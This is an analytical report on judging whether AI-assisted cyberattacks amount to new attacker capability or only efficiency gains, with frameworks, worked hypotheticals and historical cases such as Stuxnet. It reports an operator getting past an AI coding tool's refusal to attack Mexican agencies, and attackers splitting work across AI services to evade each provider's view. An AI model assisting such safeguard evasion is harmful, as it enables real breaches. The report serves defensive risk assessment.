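# Warning signs that AI misuse has moved from faster attacks to new capabilities

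## How AI misuse is observed and why the distinction matters

People who attack computer networks use AI much as everyone else does, to write, translate, read documents and fix code. Security specialists use the term "threat actor" for any person, group or state agency that carries out or attempts attacks. In May 2025 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it almost certain that threat actors were already using AI at several points in their attacks. Its report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, also forecast that AI would mostly improve existing methods over that period and would not create new ones.

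Such a forecast may no longer hold. AI may only help the same attackers do the same things faster, more cheaply or more often, which is an efficiency gain. Or it may let some of them do what they, or anyone, could not have done without it, which is a new capability. Published assessments have shifted. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, early 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, found more speed and scale but no disruptive change. The title of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) refers to a "significant threshold" being crossed. To judge between these assessments, a reader needs to know how an attack runs and who can see AI being used in it.

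### The stages of an ordinary intrusion

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a manufacturer with a few hundred employees. It begins with reconnaissance, which mostly means reading to find staff names and job titles, the format of company email addresses, and which systems face the internet and what software they run. Language models are good at this. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Microsoft has observed North Korean threat actors using the models to profile valuable targets and study published software flaws.

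Next the group needs a way in. It might send deceptive emails (phishing), using AI to write fluent, well-targeted messages in bulk. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that recipients were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on traditionally written ones. The group might instead log in with a stolen password, which requires no malicious software. In 2025, 82 percent of the intrusions that defenders detected involved no malicious software.

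The group might instead get in through a flaw in the company's software. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Once the software's maker issues a fix, the exploit works only against owners who have not installed it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the maker, or an attack that uses one before a fix exists, so owners have nothing to install. Finding one has traditionally taken experts months, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, and that kind of effort largely limited advanced attacks to skilled and well-funded actors. The NCSC expected AI's most significant contribution to be in finding flaws and writing exploits. It observed that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days.

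One employee's laptop seldom holds what intruders are after, so they move through the network, collecting more passwords and wider permissions until they reach the important servers, while trying to stay unnoticed. This used to require a competent person to read each result and choose the next step. Much of that work can be taken over by an agent framework, which is software that lets AI models plan, use tools and carry out many steps with little human direction. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC has seen threat actors adopt frameworks designed for red teaming, the practice of attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weak points. The agency said these tools work faster than people, search more exhaustively and cost little to run.

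The last stage is theft or damage. The group copies files, may also lock the originals, and demands payment. Because there is often a lot of stolen data, somebody has to search it for the contracts or personal records that would pressure the victim to pay. The NCSC lists processing stolen data among the tasks for which attackers already used AI.

Similarly, in a real breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, one operator used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance across hundreds of servers and to rework exploits quickly. Claude Code at first refused to help with the reconnaissance. The operator went from that refusal to a live attack in 40 minutes, according to CSIS, and personally directed every stage.

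Defenders have standard ways of recording an attack. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin devised the Cyberattack Chain, which divides an attack into seven ordered stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. MITRE ATT&CK is more detailed. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' behaviour, which MITRE began in 2013. In ATT&CK, a "tactic" is the attacker's reason for an action, such as obtaining passwords, a "technique" is the means, and a "procedure" is the specific way somebody did it in a real attack. Security writers abbreviate the three as "TTPs". The part covering company networks had 15 tactics and 227 techniques in the October 2026 edition, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records the addition of AI-enabled techniques and of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

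An attack technique missing from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is not necessarily new, because MITRE compiles the catalogue mainly from public reports and so misses attacks that nobody has noticed or published. It is easier to make the opposite mistake, which is to assume that an attack using only catalogued techniques involves no new capability. An entry shows that someone has used a technique, not that anyone could. A beginner who carries out ten catalogued techniques with AI's help leaves a familiar-looking record, but may have done something that a beginner could not have done a year earlier.

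Analysts therefore speak of uplift, the difference AI makes to what an attacker achieves compared with the best available alternative. Judging uplift requires a baseline of what attackers could do without the AI system, and with what resources. If our criminal group could have hired a translator for its phishing emails, or downloaded a free tool that scans for the same flaws, its heavy use of AI may provide very little uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks, from "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Evidence that an attacker used AI is not enough to establish which kind of uplift occurred, if any.

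### Who can see what

AI developers have the closest view of what the model contributed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read what an account holder asked for, in what order, and how that person tried to get around a refusal. Google's analysts have catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, and Rodriguez and colleagues built their study on that collection. These are attempts, though. A developer may see someone request a piece of code and never learn whether it worked on a victim. (An agent gives away more, because the result of each step usually comes back to the model.)

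Developers also see only their own customers. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, without an account that a developer could inspect. The NCSC, quoted by Martin, said that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and cutting their costs, largely because attack frameworks are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which programs send requests to a model, and a reseller of that access stands between the developer and the real user. Attackers who use the big commercial services may also split the work between them, as the operator in Mexico did, so that each company sees only part of it. A drop in misuse at one careful developer could therefore mean that attackers have given up on AI or that they have moved to other models or services.

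Security firms see AI misuse from the victim's side. They examine the logs and tools left behind after a breach and can establish what the attack achieved, but they mostly have to guess what happened on the attacker's own machine. CSIS argues that AI makes this harder by removing the habits of coding and language that analysts relied on to recognise particular groups. The firms' cases are also not a representative sample, because their clients are organisations that noticed something wrong and paid for help. The NCSC considers current attack frameworks noisy and easy to detect, so firms are presumably catching a good share of them, but a quieter framework would be underrepresented in their files.

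Google, unusually, has both kinds of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) drew on investigations by Google's incident-response arm, Mandiant, on Google's AI model, Gemini, and on the group's own research.

Government agencies can draw on a wider range of evidence. According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the agency combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. It may know what a foreign service intends, which cannot be learned from log files. But an agency can easily miss a case in which a company pays its extortionists and tells nobody, and outsiders cannot check a judgement that rests on secret material. Official statements also need to be read carefully. According to Martin, the NCSC said in November 2026 that the tools AI agents were using "provide no new capability the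 typical threat actor would have access to". This statement is about typical threat actors and does not cover what the same tools do for a novice.

Of these sources, only tests of models can give warning before attacks happen. Some tests are short puzzles or knowledge questions. Others are uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform with AI than without it, or cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest range so far. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers did not deliberately build in a way to break in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber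 test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

That is strong evidence about the models but much weaker evidence about attackers. AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users face. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to alarms, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes these caveats and another that is important here, which is that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The test may also have understated what the models can do, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a person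 steering them could have improved the results.

Real networks are also not always harder to attack than simulated ones. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Still, a capability shown in tests may not lead to real-world harm for some time. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November 2026 software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

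### What hangs on the verdict

If AI only makes attacks more efficient, defenders mostly need to do more of what they already do. They should install fixes sooner, protect logins better and expect more attempts. CSIS takes this view and warns that defenders who fixate on hypothetical AI-made zero-days risk "preparing for the wrong fight". The NCSC's experience up to November 2026 supports this view, as the agency said that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

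A new capability does a different kind of damage because it undermines the assumptions behind a plan. Our manufacturer has probably never written its assumptions down, but they might be that only governments can afford zero-days, that nobody has the patience to find the forgotten server in the warehouse, and that a small security team working office hours will notice an intruder in time. If AI makes any of these false, the plan can fail even if the company carries it out perfectly, and the company needs a different design. For a world in which models find many flaws, CSIS recommends dividing networks so that no single flaw can lead to a full compromise, instead of trying to patch every flaw before someone finds it.

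AI developers face the same judgement when they decide whether to release a model. Anthropic gave only a select group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious zero-day flaws in testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards even though it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI's results support that rating. If developers overestimate what attackers would gain from a model, they keep a useful tool from defenders, who need to find the same flaws to fix them. Underestimating the gain may give attackers something they could not have built or bought.

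Faster attacks and new capabilities are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the IT company fromIT, the NCSC's position is that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, but that none of the advice is new and organisations simply have to follow it faster. Speed alone can make a risk analysis out of date. A company that installs fixes once a month is reasonably safe from attackers who need six weeks to write an exploit, but it is at risk once the same attackers, using the same methods, need only three days.

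## Deciding what counts as a new capability

When attackers start writing exploits in days instead of weeks, some analysts would say they have gained a new capability, and others would say they have only sped up. In much of the published disagreement about AI misuse, people likewise agree on what happened but apply different tests for what counts as a new capability.

These tests can give opposite results for the same incident. In a hypothetical case, a beginner who has never broken into a computer system uses an AI model to steal patient files from a chain of four dental clinics, exploiting a well-known flaw and approving every step. The method is old, the model did not act alone, and any professional could have done it. But the beginner could not have done it a year earlier, and a professional would not have bothered with such a small target.

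### Five competing tests

Under one strict test, an attack shows a new capability only if it used a technique that nobody had seen before. CSIS relies on this test when it argues that AI has not altered the core methods of cybercrime, since ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), deception of employees and password theft all existed already. An analyst can apply the test without knowing anything about the attacker, but the result depends on how finely the analyst describes the attack. None of the operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) depended on an entirely novel technique, yet one of the groups had found previously unknown flaws in security products. An analyst could count that as new because the flaws were unknown, or as familiar because attackers already broke in through flaws.

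Someone who looks up each step of an attack separately in a catalogue can also miss a change in how attackers combine the steps. In a separate analysis, Anthropic fitted all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity into MITRE's ATT&CK categories. But the behaviours that set the highest-risk actors apart, such as letting AI direct a whole attack, had no entries of their own at the time.

The test of wider access is whether someone carried out a known attack that was previously beyond them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to expand existing threats in this way. Their example was personalised phishing by an attacker who does not speak the victim's language. The dental thief passes this test easily. The test is harder to apply in a real case, because an investigator has to know who the attacker was and what that person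 could do before. Investigators used to infer skill from the quality of the work, but Anthropic now considers an operation's sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind it.

Another test is whether attackers have begun to hit targets that were not worth the effort before. Brundage and colleagues group this change with wider access and a higher rate of attack. That grouping is reasonable for a forecast but awkward for deciding whether a capability is new, because a higher rate alone is an efficiency gain.

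Autonomy, meaning that an operation ran without human direction, is a poor measure of harm. Several of the most serious compromises that Anthropic reported in September 2026 came from operations in which a person directed every step. If software does alone what a hired assistant could have done under supervision, the attacker only saves wages. Autonomy matters more where the need for human direction was the obstacle. Brundage and colleagues gave two examples. No team of people could choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm, and malicious software inside a network with no outside connection must make its own choices because it cannot receive orders.

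The most demanding test is whether AI achieved something beyond the best human attackers. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) says that AI agents sometimes surpass elite hackers, but that the most skilled people will probably keep an edge for now. Both can be true, because the paper distinguishes speed, scale, scope and sophistication, and an agent can be useful by excelling in only one of them. The paper cites a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which seven teams' AI systems found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time. A good expert might have found any one of those flaws, but whether any group of experts could have found all 54 that quickly is a different question. A claim that AI has gone "beyond human" should therefore specify which comparison it makes.

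Several of these tests contribute to the definition of a new capability, which is something that this attacker, or any attacker, could not have achieved without AI. If only some people needed AI, because they lacked the skill or staff, the result is wider access, whereas a result that nobody could have achieved without AI is a new attack. A previously unseen technique is evidence of a new attack but does not prove one, since people also invent techniques without AI. Autonomy counts only when it produces a result that human direction could not have produced.

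### The counterfactual test

"Could not have achieved without AI" is a claim about something that did not happen, so it needs a comparison, which in AI policy is usually called marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues used the term for the risk that openly downloadable models add beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. They judged that risk to be low for the automated detection of software flaws, partly because earlier tools already did this work. They wrote in February 2024, two years before Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, so any answer to the counterfactual test needs a date.

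OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, contains a more exact version. An outcome is "net new" if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without advanced AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The policy covers only catastrophic harm, which excludes a theft from dental clinics, but the definition is useful for smaller harms too. Under it, a familiar attack can count as new because of who carried it out or what it cost, whereas the test of unseen techniques would not count that attack as new.

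The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a capability counts as new. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which one they use. Some companies now measure their models against their competitors' models, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*.

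Suppose that 5 in every 100 beginners can complete a certain attack without AI, and that each of six successive AI models raises the figure by 5, so that 35 in 100 succeed with the last one. An evaluator who compares each model with its predecessor could accurately report six small increases, even though beginners using the last model are seven times as likely to succeed as those without AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparing each model with its predecessor as a "slippery slope", particularly for open models, because nobody can recall them after release.

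Each baseline suits a different question. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know what it adds to the models attackers already have. An official asking whether AI has changed what attackers can do needs a baseline without AI, because comparing each model only with earlier ones would split the change into small steps that are easy to miss. The baseline without AI should still include today's ordinary software. Scanning tools and criminal services have improved since 2021 for reasons unrelated to AI, and an official using a 2021 baseline would attribute all of that improvement to AI.

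### Finding the constraint that AI might remove

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind add a third category, "novel risks from autonomous systems", to throughput uplift and capability uplift. It covers automated reconnaissance, automated deception and agents that could make attacks more effective and harder to notice. Throughput uplift is close to what this report calls an efficiency gain, and capability uplift is close to wider access. The third category is harder to place, because automated reconnaissance may uncover something no human team would have found, or it may just finish the usual reading sooner.

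Rodriguez and colleagues' method for measuring uplift is more helpful than their categories. Economists track inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year, and the team proposes doing the same for attacks. They first assemble a basket of typical attacks, such as phishing and zero-day attacks, and divide each into stages. For every stage, they ask how much time, labour and specialist knowledge it has traditionally required, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. A stage where these difficulties hold attackers up is a bottleneck.

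The next step is to build tests for the bottlenecks. These tests should measure how much faster someone completes the stage with AI, how reliably, with how much less expertise, and across how many targets. The last step combines the measurements into a score for how much a model changes the resources needed across the whole basket. The underlying argument is that the main danger lies in AI easing stages that used to require a lot of resources or that less skilled attackers couldn't complete at all. It matters less when AI eases a stage that everyone could already manage.

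In early 2025 the team ran its tests on an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40 percent on avoiding detection, 30 percent on writing malicious software, 11 percent on gathering information and 6 percent on exploiting flaws. These numbers are long out of date as a measure of what AI can do, given what AISI has since seen on its hardest cyber range. The pattern was still informative, because most public worry concerned exploits and the model was much better at avoiding detection. However, the published results are mostly solve rates, which still have to be converted into the cost comparison the method calls for.

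Bottlenecks also explain why heavy use of AI can change very little. *Constraint Migration* (2026) treats an operation as a series of stages in which the slowest stage sets the pace. Its central theorem is that output rises only if every original bottleneck improves. For example, a hypothetical extortion group that each month can research 50 companies, break into 10 and search the stolen files of 4 completes four extortions a month. If AI made the research ten times faster, the group would still complete four, but if AI made the searching ten times faster, output would rise to ten because breaking in would become the new bottleneck.

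The theorem deals only with volume, and a group that goes from four extortions to ten may be doing what it did before. But the theorem shows that an analyst should ask what was limiting the attacker before asking how impressive the AI's contribution looks. It also suggests that the next limit will be the work people still have to do. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. If a criminal has to negotiate every ransom personally, that work limits the number of paying victims, however many networks the agents get into.

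### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly an operation moves, for example from first access to data theft. Scale is how many victims an attacker can handle. Depth is the least clearly defined. Anthropic refers both to attackers covering a deeper surface area and to the breadth and depth of knowledge they can draw on, so depth seems to include how far they get into a victim's systems and how much expertise they need once there.

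Of speed, scale and depth, depth is the most likely to reveal a new capability. Suppose the extortion group reaches a victim's backups, which run on obscure software that no one in the group understands. If the model provided the missing knowledge, the group has done something it could not do before. Speed and scale more often indicate efficiency gains, but they can also change the result, as when an intruder is gone before the security team has read the first alarm.

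Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide uplift differently, into a higher chance of success, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after bigger or better-defended victims. They estimate yearly harm from four factors, which in simplified form multiply together:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

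In a hypothetical example, 10 attackers each make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and each success causes $100,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. That harm doubles to $2 million if there are 20 attackers or if the original 10 make 40 attempts each. The extra attackers may be people who previously lacked the skill, which would be wider access, while the extra attempts are probably an efficiency gain. A rise in total losses does not show which has happened, so analysts have to examine each factor separately.

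Murray and colleagues did this for nine kinds of attack. In their models, the best AI of the time raised the risk from seven of them above a baseline with little or no AI, and no single factor explained most of the increase across the nine. Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the attacks, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the rest. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures. The result is weak evidence against the assumption that AI only increases the volume of attacks.

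### How cost alone can change the threat

An attacker who works for money needs an attack to bring in more than it costs. A fall in cost can therefore make whole groups of victims profitable to attack for the first time, as well as making existing attacks more efficient.

In a hypothetical attack with a 5 percent chance of success and a $100,000 payout, each attempt brings in $5,000 on average. If an attempt costs $20,000, a sensible criminal won't make it. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the criminal will make an average profit of $3,000 per attempt, even though the technique, the chance of success and the payout haven't changed.

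| Invented victim | Payout | Average value of an attempt | Result at a cost of $20,000 | Result at a cost of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shop | $30,000 | $1,500 | loss of $18,500 | loss of $500 |
| Mid-sized manufacturer | $100,000 | $5,000 | loss of $15,000 | gain of $3,000 |
| Large bank | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | gain of $80,000 | gain of $98,000 |

Little has changed for the bank. It was already worth attacking, and its attackers now keep more of the money. The manufacturer has become worth attacking, although it has done nothing differently. Before AI, an attempt was profitable only if the victim could yield more than $400,000. The threshold is now $40,000, so every organisation between those two figures has lost a protection it may not have known it had. This change is also sudden. If the cost of an attempt had fallen from $20,000 to $6,000, the manufacturer would still not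 have been worth attacking, but a further fall to $4,000 would have made it a target.

Real criminals don't follow this calculation exactly. They worry about arrest, and a small group will probably attack the richest victims first while its time is scarce. Defenders can also make an attack unprofitable again. If the attack costs $2,000, the manufacturer can do this by cutting the attacker's chance of success below 2 percent.

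*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) uses a similar model, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit. This explains why criminals have mostly ignored little-used software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. It also explains why attackers have had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each one, since tailoring takes human labour that nobody could afford for a million victims.

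To test whether AI removes that choice, Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Conventional software found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95 percent of what it flagged was correct. It also found potential blackmail material that no search for a fixed pattern would catch, including an executive's affair with a colleague. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the cheapest AI services cost $60 to $100, so in early 2025 the AI search was still expensive to run on everyone. The researchers argued that prices would keep falling.

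### The objection that this is still only efficiency

CSIS argues that less operator time per attack is "a change in timelines, not in type". On this view, the manufacturer in the table faces the same ransomware that banks have faced for years and should protect itself in the same way. Also, if saving operator time counted as a new capability, almost any improvement in criminals' tools would count, and the term would no longer distinguish new capabilities from ordinary improvements.

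The reply is that the lower price put a sustained campaign against mid-sized manufacturers within the criminals' means. At the old price, a group with the skill and $20,000 to spare could have attacked the manufacturer once, but it could not have made a living that way. Twenty attempts would have cost $400,000 and brought in, on average, a single payment of $100,000. At $2,000 each, twenty attempts cost $40,000 for the same average payment. The campaign therefore meets the definition of a new capability, even though no single attack in it would.

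Security writer Bruce Schneier argues that differences of degree can become differences of kind. His example in *How AI Will Change Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2024) is high-speed share trading, which he considers fundamentally different from ordinary trading although both consist of buying and selling. Not every large difference is a difference of kind, however, and it is fair to worry that the definition could be stretched too far. A fall in cost should therefore count as creating a new capability only if it has let attackers achieve an outcome, or reach a class of victim, that cost had previously put out of reach. Criminals who attack twice as many banks as last year have become more efficient, even if they do far more damage than a beginner who has just acquired a new capability.

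Part of the dispute is about wording. CSIS accepts that AI expands who can carry out these attacks, which means the same as wider access. Its advice on patching and passwords can also be right, because defenders may need familiar measures against a new capability. The disagreement is about more than wording for organisations that relied largely on being too small to be worth attacking.

### A decision procedure

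An analyst with a reported incident can work through four questions in order.

1. **Who acted?** Establish the attacker's skill, staff and money before AI, from past operations if there are any. The sophistication of the attack itself is poor evidence.
2. **What did they achieve?** Count results, such as systems entered, data taken or money paid. Requests to a model and attempts that failed do not count.
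3. **What could they have done without AI?** Compare with the best alternative this attacker could realistically have used, including free tools, hired help and criminal services. Write down the baseline and its date.
4. **Which constraint disappeared?** Name it: knowledge, labour, money, time, or the limits of what any person can do.

If the attacker had the time and money to get the same result by a slower or more expensive method, AI has brought an efficiency gain. If the attacker lacked the skill or staff to do it any other way, AI has widened access. If nobody could have done it without AI, the attack is new. Often the evidence will not settle this last point, and such cases should be recorded as unresolved, not counted as efficiency gains by default.

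A hypothetical gang of three has extorted money from mid-sized companies for years, about two a month. It starts using AI to read stolen files and within three months has blackmailed thirty small law firms, threatening each with the publication of its most embarrassing client letters. This counts as wider access rather than an efficiency gain, even though the attackers are the same people and break in the same way, because AI removed a labour constraint. Without AI, they could only have locked the firms' files, and these firms had good backups and would have refused to pay. Reading thirty archives themselves would have taken all three most of a year, and hiring readers would have cost more than the firms paid. The classification would be different if the firms had paid because their files were locked and had never seen the letters, since the reading would then have contributed nothing to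 the result.

A student with no experience might point an agent framework at a town library and have a copy of its membership list by morning. Two of the five tests suggest a new capability, because a beginner succeeded and the agent worked overnight without supervision. But the agent exploited an old flaw that the library had not fixed. A free tool that uses no AI exploits the same flaw, with a video explaining how, and other beginners had used it to steal from similar libraries the year before. The agent saved the student a weekend of following instructions, which is an efficiency gain. If the free tool had failed on the library's unusual network and the agent had found its own way through, the agent would have supplied knowledge the student lacked, and the same theft would have counted as wider access.

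## How earlier jumps in attack capability were noticed

The four questions above apply to an attack that somebody has already found and understood. Defenders want to notice a new capability sooner than that, and earlier changes in attack technology give some idea of how long noticing takes. For each change, it helps to know when the capability first existed, when somebody first used it in an attack, and when defenders understood that something had changed. The definitions still apply if "AI" stands for the tool or event that caused the change.

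### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, computers across the American research internet began to slow down because of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The graduate student Robert Morris had released it at about five o'clock. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) gives a chronology of the night. Staff at Stanford found the worm at nine. Administrators at Berkeley found it soon after ten, because of an unusual load on one machine, and at 2:38 in the morning a colleague there wrote to a mailing list, "We are under attack." Spafford, at Purdue University, thought the overload was a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. A warning had already arrived by email, but Spafford could not open it because the machines were overloaded.

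Defenders therefore needed less than ten hours, but much of that speed was due to the worm's design. A new copy normally checked whether another was already running on the same machine, but one in seven skipped the check and kept running indefinitely, so copies accumulated until the machines were overloaded. Experts consulted for *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, believed a slightly better program could have gone unnoticed for weeks.

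Little in the worm was new. It used flaws in common programs, guessed passwords from word lists and moved between machines that accepted logins from each other without a password. Researchers at Xerox had described harmless worms in 1982. But according to GAO, it was the first such program to spread over a network automatically. No group of people could have broken into so many computers by hand in one night, so it was a new kind of attack. Nobody knows exactly how many computers it infected. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly came from an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected, which someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher put the total between 1,000 and 3,000.

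GAO found that users did not know whom to tell about the worm, and an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it took more than a day to get through the clogged network. Within days, the Defense Department ordered the creation of the country's first computer emergency response team, in Pittsburgh, according to *The Morris Worm*.

### Metasploit and the exploit kits

Metasploit is a free toolkit that collects exploits in one program and runs them all in a common way. Its creator, HD Moore, was a security consultant who found most public exploit code useless for professional work because it had fixed settings and undocumented limits. The first version, released in October 2003, contained 11 exploits. In *Metasploit and Money* (2010), Moore recalls that most people ignored it or called it a terrible idea. When the second version came out in April 2004, experienced exploit writers dismissed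 it as a wrapper around other people's work, although Moore and a colleague had rewritten all 19 of its exploits. By December 2012 there were 1,000, according to Rapid7, the company that had bought the project (*Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits*, 2012).

By January 2005, people were arguing about whether exploit tools gave beginners abilities they did not already have. *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits* (Fisher, 2005) described how a user could choose an exploit, enter an address and launch the attack in a few clicks. Critics said that this let less-skilled attackers into systems they could not otherwise have entered. Moore replied that most of the exploits were based on public code, so beginners already had them. This marginal-risk argument is weak if, as Moore's later account suggests, public code needed an expert to make it reliable, because beginners could not then have used it instead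 of the tool.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, tried to find out who was using the Metasploit toolkit. They launched its attacks against a copy of their own decoy computers, recorded the traffic, and looked for the same patterns in four years of data from about 50 decoy sites in 30 countries. Attacks that matched a new exploit peaked about a day after its release and faded within another day or two. The researchers had expected a slower rise and fall because they thought beginners would hear of each exploit by word of mouth. They concluded that organised groups were watching for each release.

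If so, Metasploit mainly made already capable attackers more efficient. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers saw few attacks and their decoys mostly caught scans of the whole internet. The decoys would not have recorded a beginner's attack on one particular school. Some attacks also came before the official release, which suggests the attackers got the code elsewhere.

The criminal version of the same idea, the exploit kit, is easier to classify. It is ready-made server software that checks a visitor's browser for known flaws and uses one of them to install whatever malicious program the customer supplies. Kits date back at least to MPack in 2006, which security firms were describing publicly by mid-2007. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) studied 77,000 malicious web addresses and found that one kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29 percent of them.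 Together the kits distributed at least 32 families of malicious software. Renting a Blackhole server cost $500 for a month, including support. This counts as wider access, because people who could never have written a browser exploit could now rent one.

An analyst waiting for new techniques would have missed this jump. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) describes an analysis of 18 exploits used by the top 20 kits, all of which relied on code from security researchers, a security firm's blog or an espionage campaign. According to *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018), a typical recent kit held only three or four exploits, and attackers kept using the same ones for almost two years before replacing them at scale.

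### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a sabotage program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It reprogrammed the industrial controllers that ran the machinery and hid the changes from the operators. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by the security company Symantec, estimated that five to ten core developers might have needed six months to build it. They would also have needed the plant's designs, matching hardware for tests, and two digital certificates stolen from other companies. The attack was new, and only a very well-resourced group could have mounted it.

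Early traces of Stuxnet appeared in different places, and each looked ordinary. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues later established in *Stuxnet 0.5* that someone had submitted a copy of an early version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. A common criminal program was using one of the Windows flaws that Stuxnet exploited by November 2008, and a security magazine published details of another in April 2009. Microsoft fixed the two flaws only in the summer and autumn of 2010. Until July 2010, Symantec's software detected Stuxnet only under the generic label "Trojan Horse".

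A small antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, reported Stuxnet in June 2010. Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist, began analysing a copy in late August and declared it a wholly directed attack on 13 September, according to his *Several reporters asked for our Stuxnet timeline, so here it is* (2010). Stuxnet was therefore discovered more than two and a half years after the first copy was submitted. Understanding it took another three months, of which less than three weeks came after a specialist in industrial equipment began analysing it.

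For years Stuxnet was considered the first attack of its kind. In 2026 the security company SentinelOne identified fast16, a program used in a 2005 attack to tamper with high-precision calculation software. Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear*, reported that its likely purpose, like Stuxnet's, was to delay Iran's nuclear programme. The attack went unrecognised for about 21 years, even though the name fast16 had appeared in a leak of US National Security Agency tools, as SecurityWeek pointed out. Any average of past delays leaves out undiscovered attacks, so it is bound to be too short.

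Langner also disputed Symantec's view of the threat in October 2010, warning that other attackers could easily copy Stuxnet without inside knowledge. Amir reported in *How the mighty have fallen* (2026) that somebody had posted a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code, possibly made with AI, for anyone to download. That would be an early but weak sign of wider access. Symantec noted that every plant configures its controllers differently, so an attacker who has the code still lacks the next target's designs.

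### Ransomware and a way to get paid

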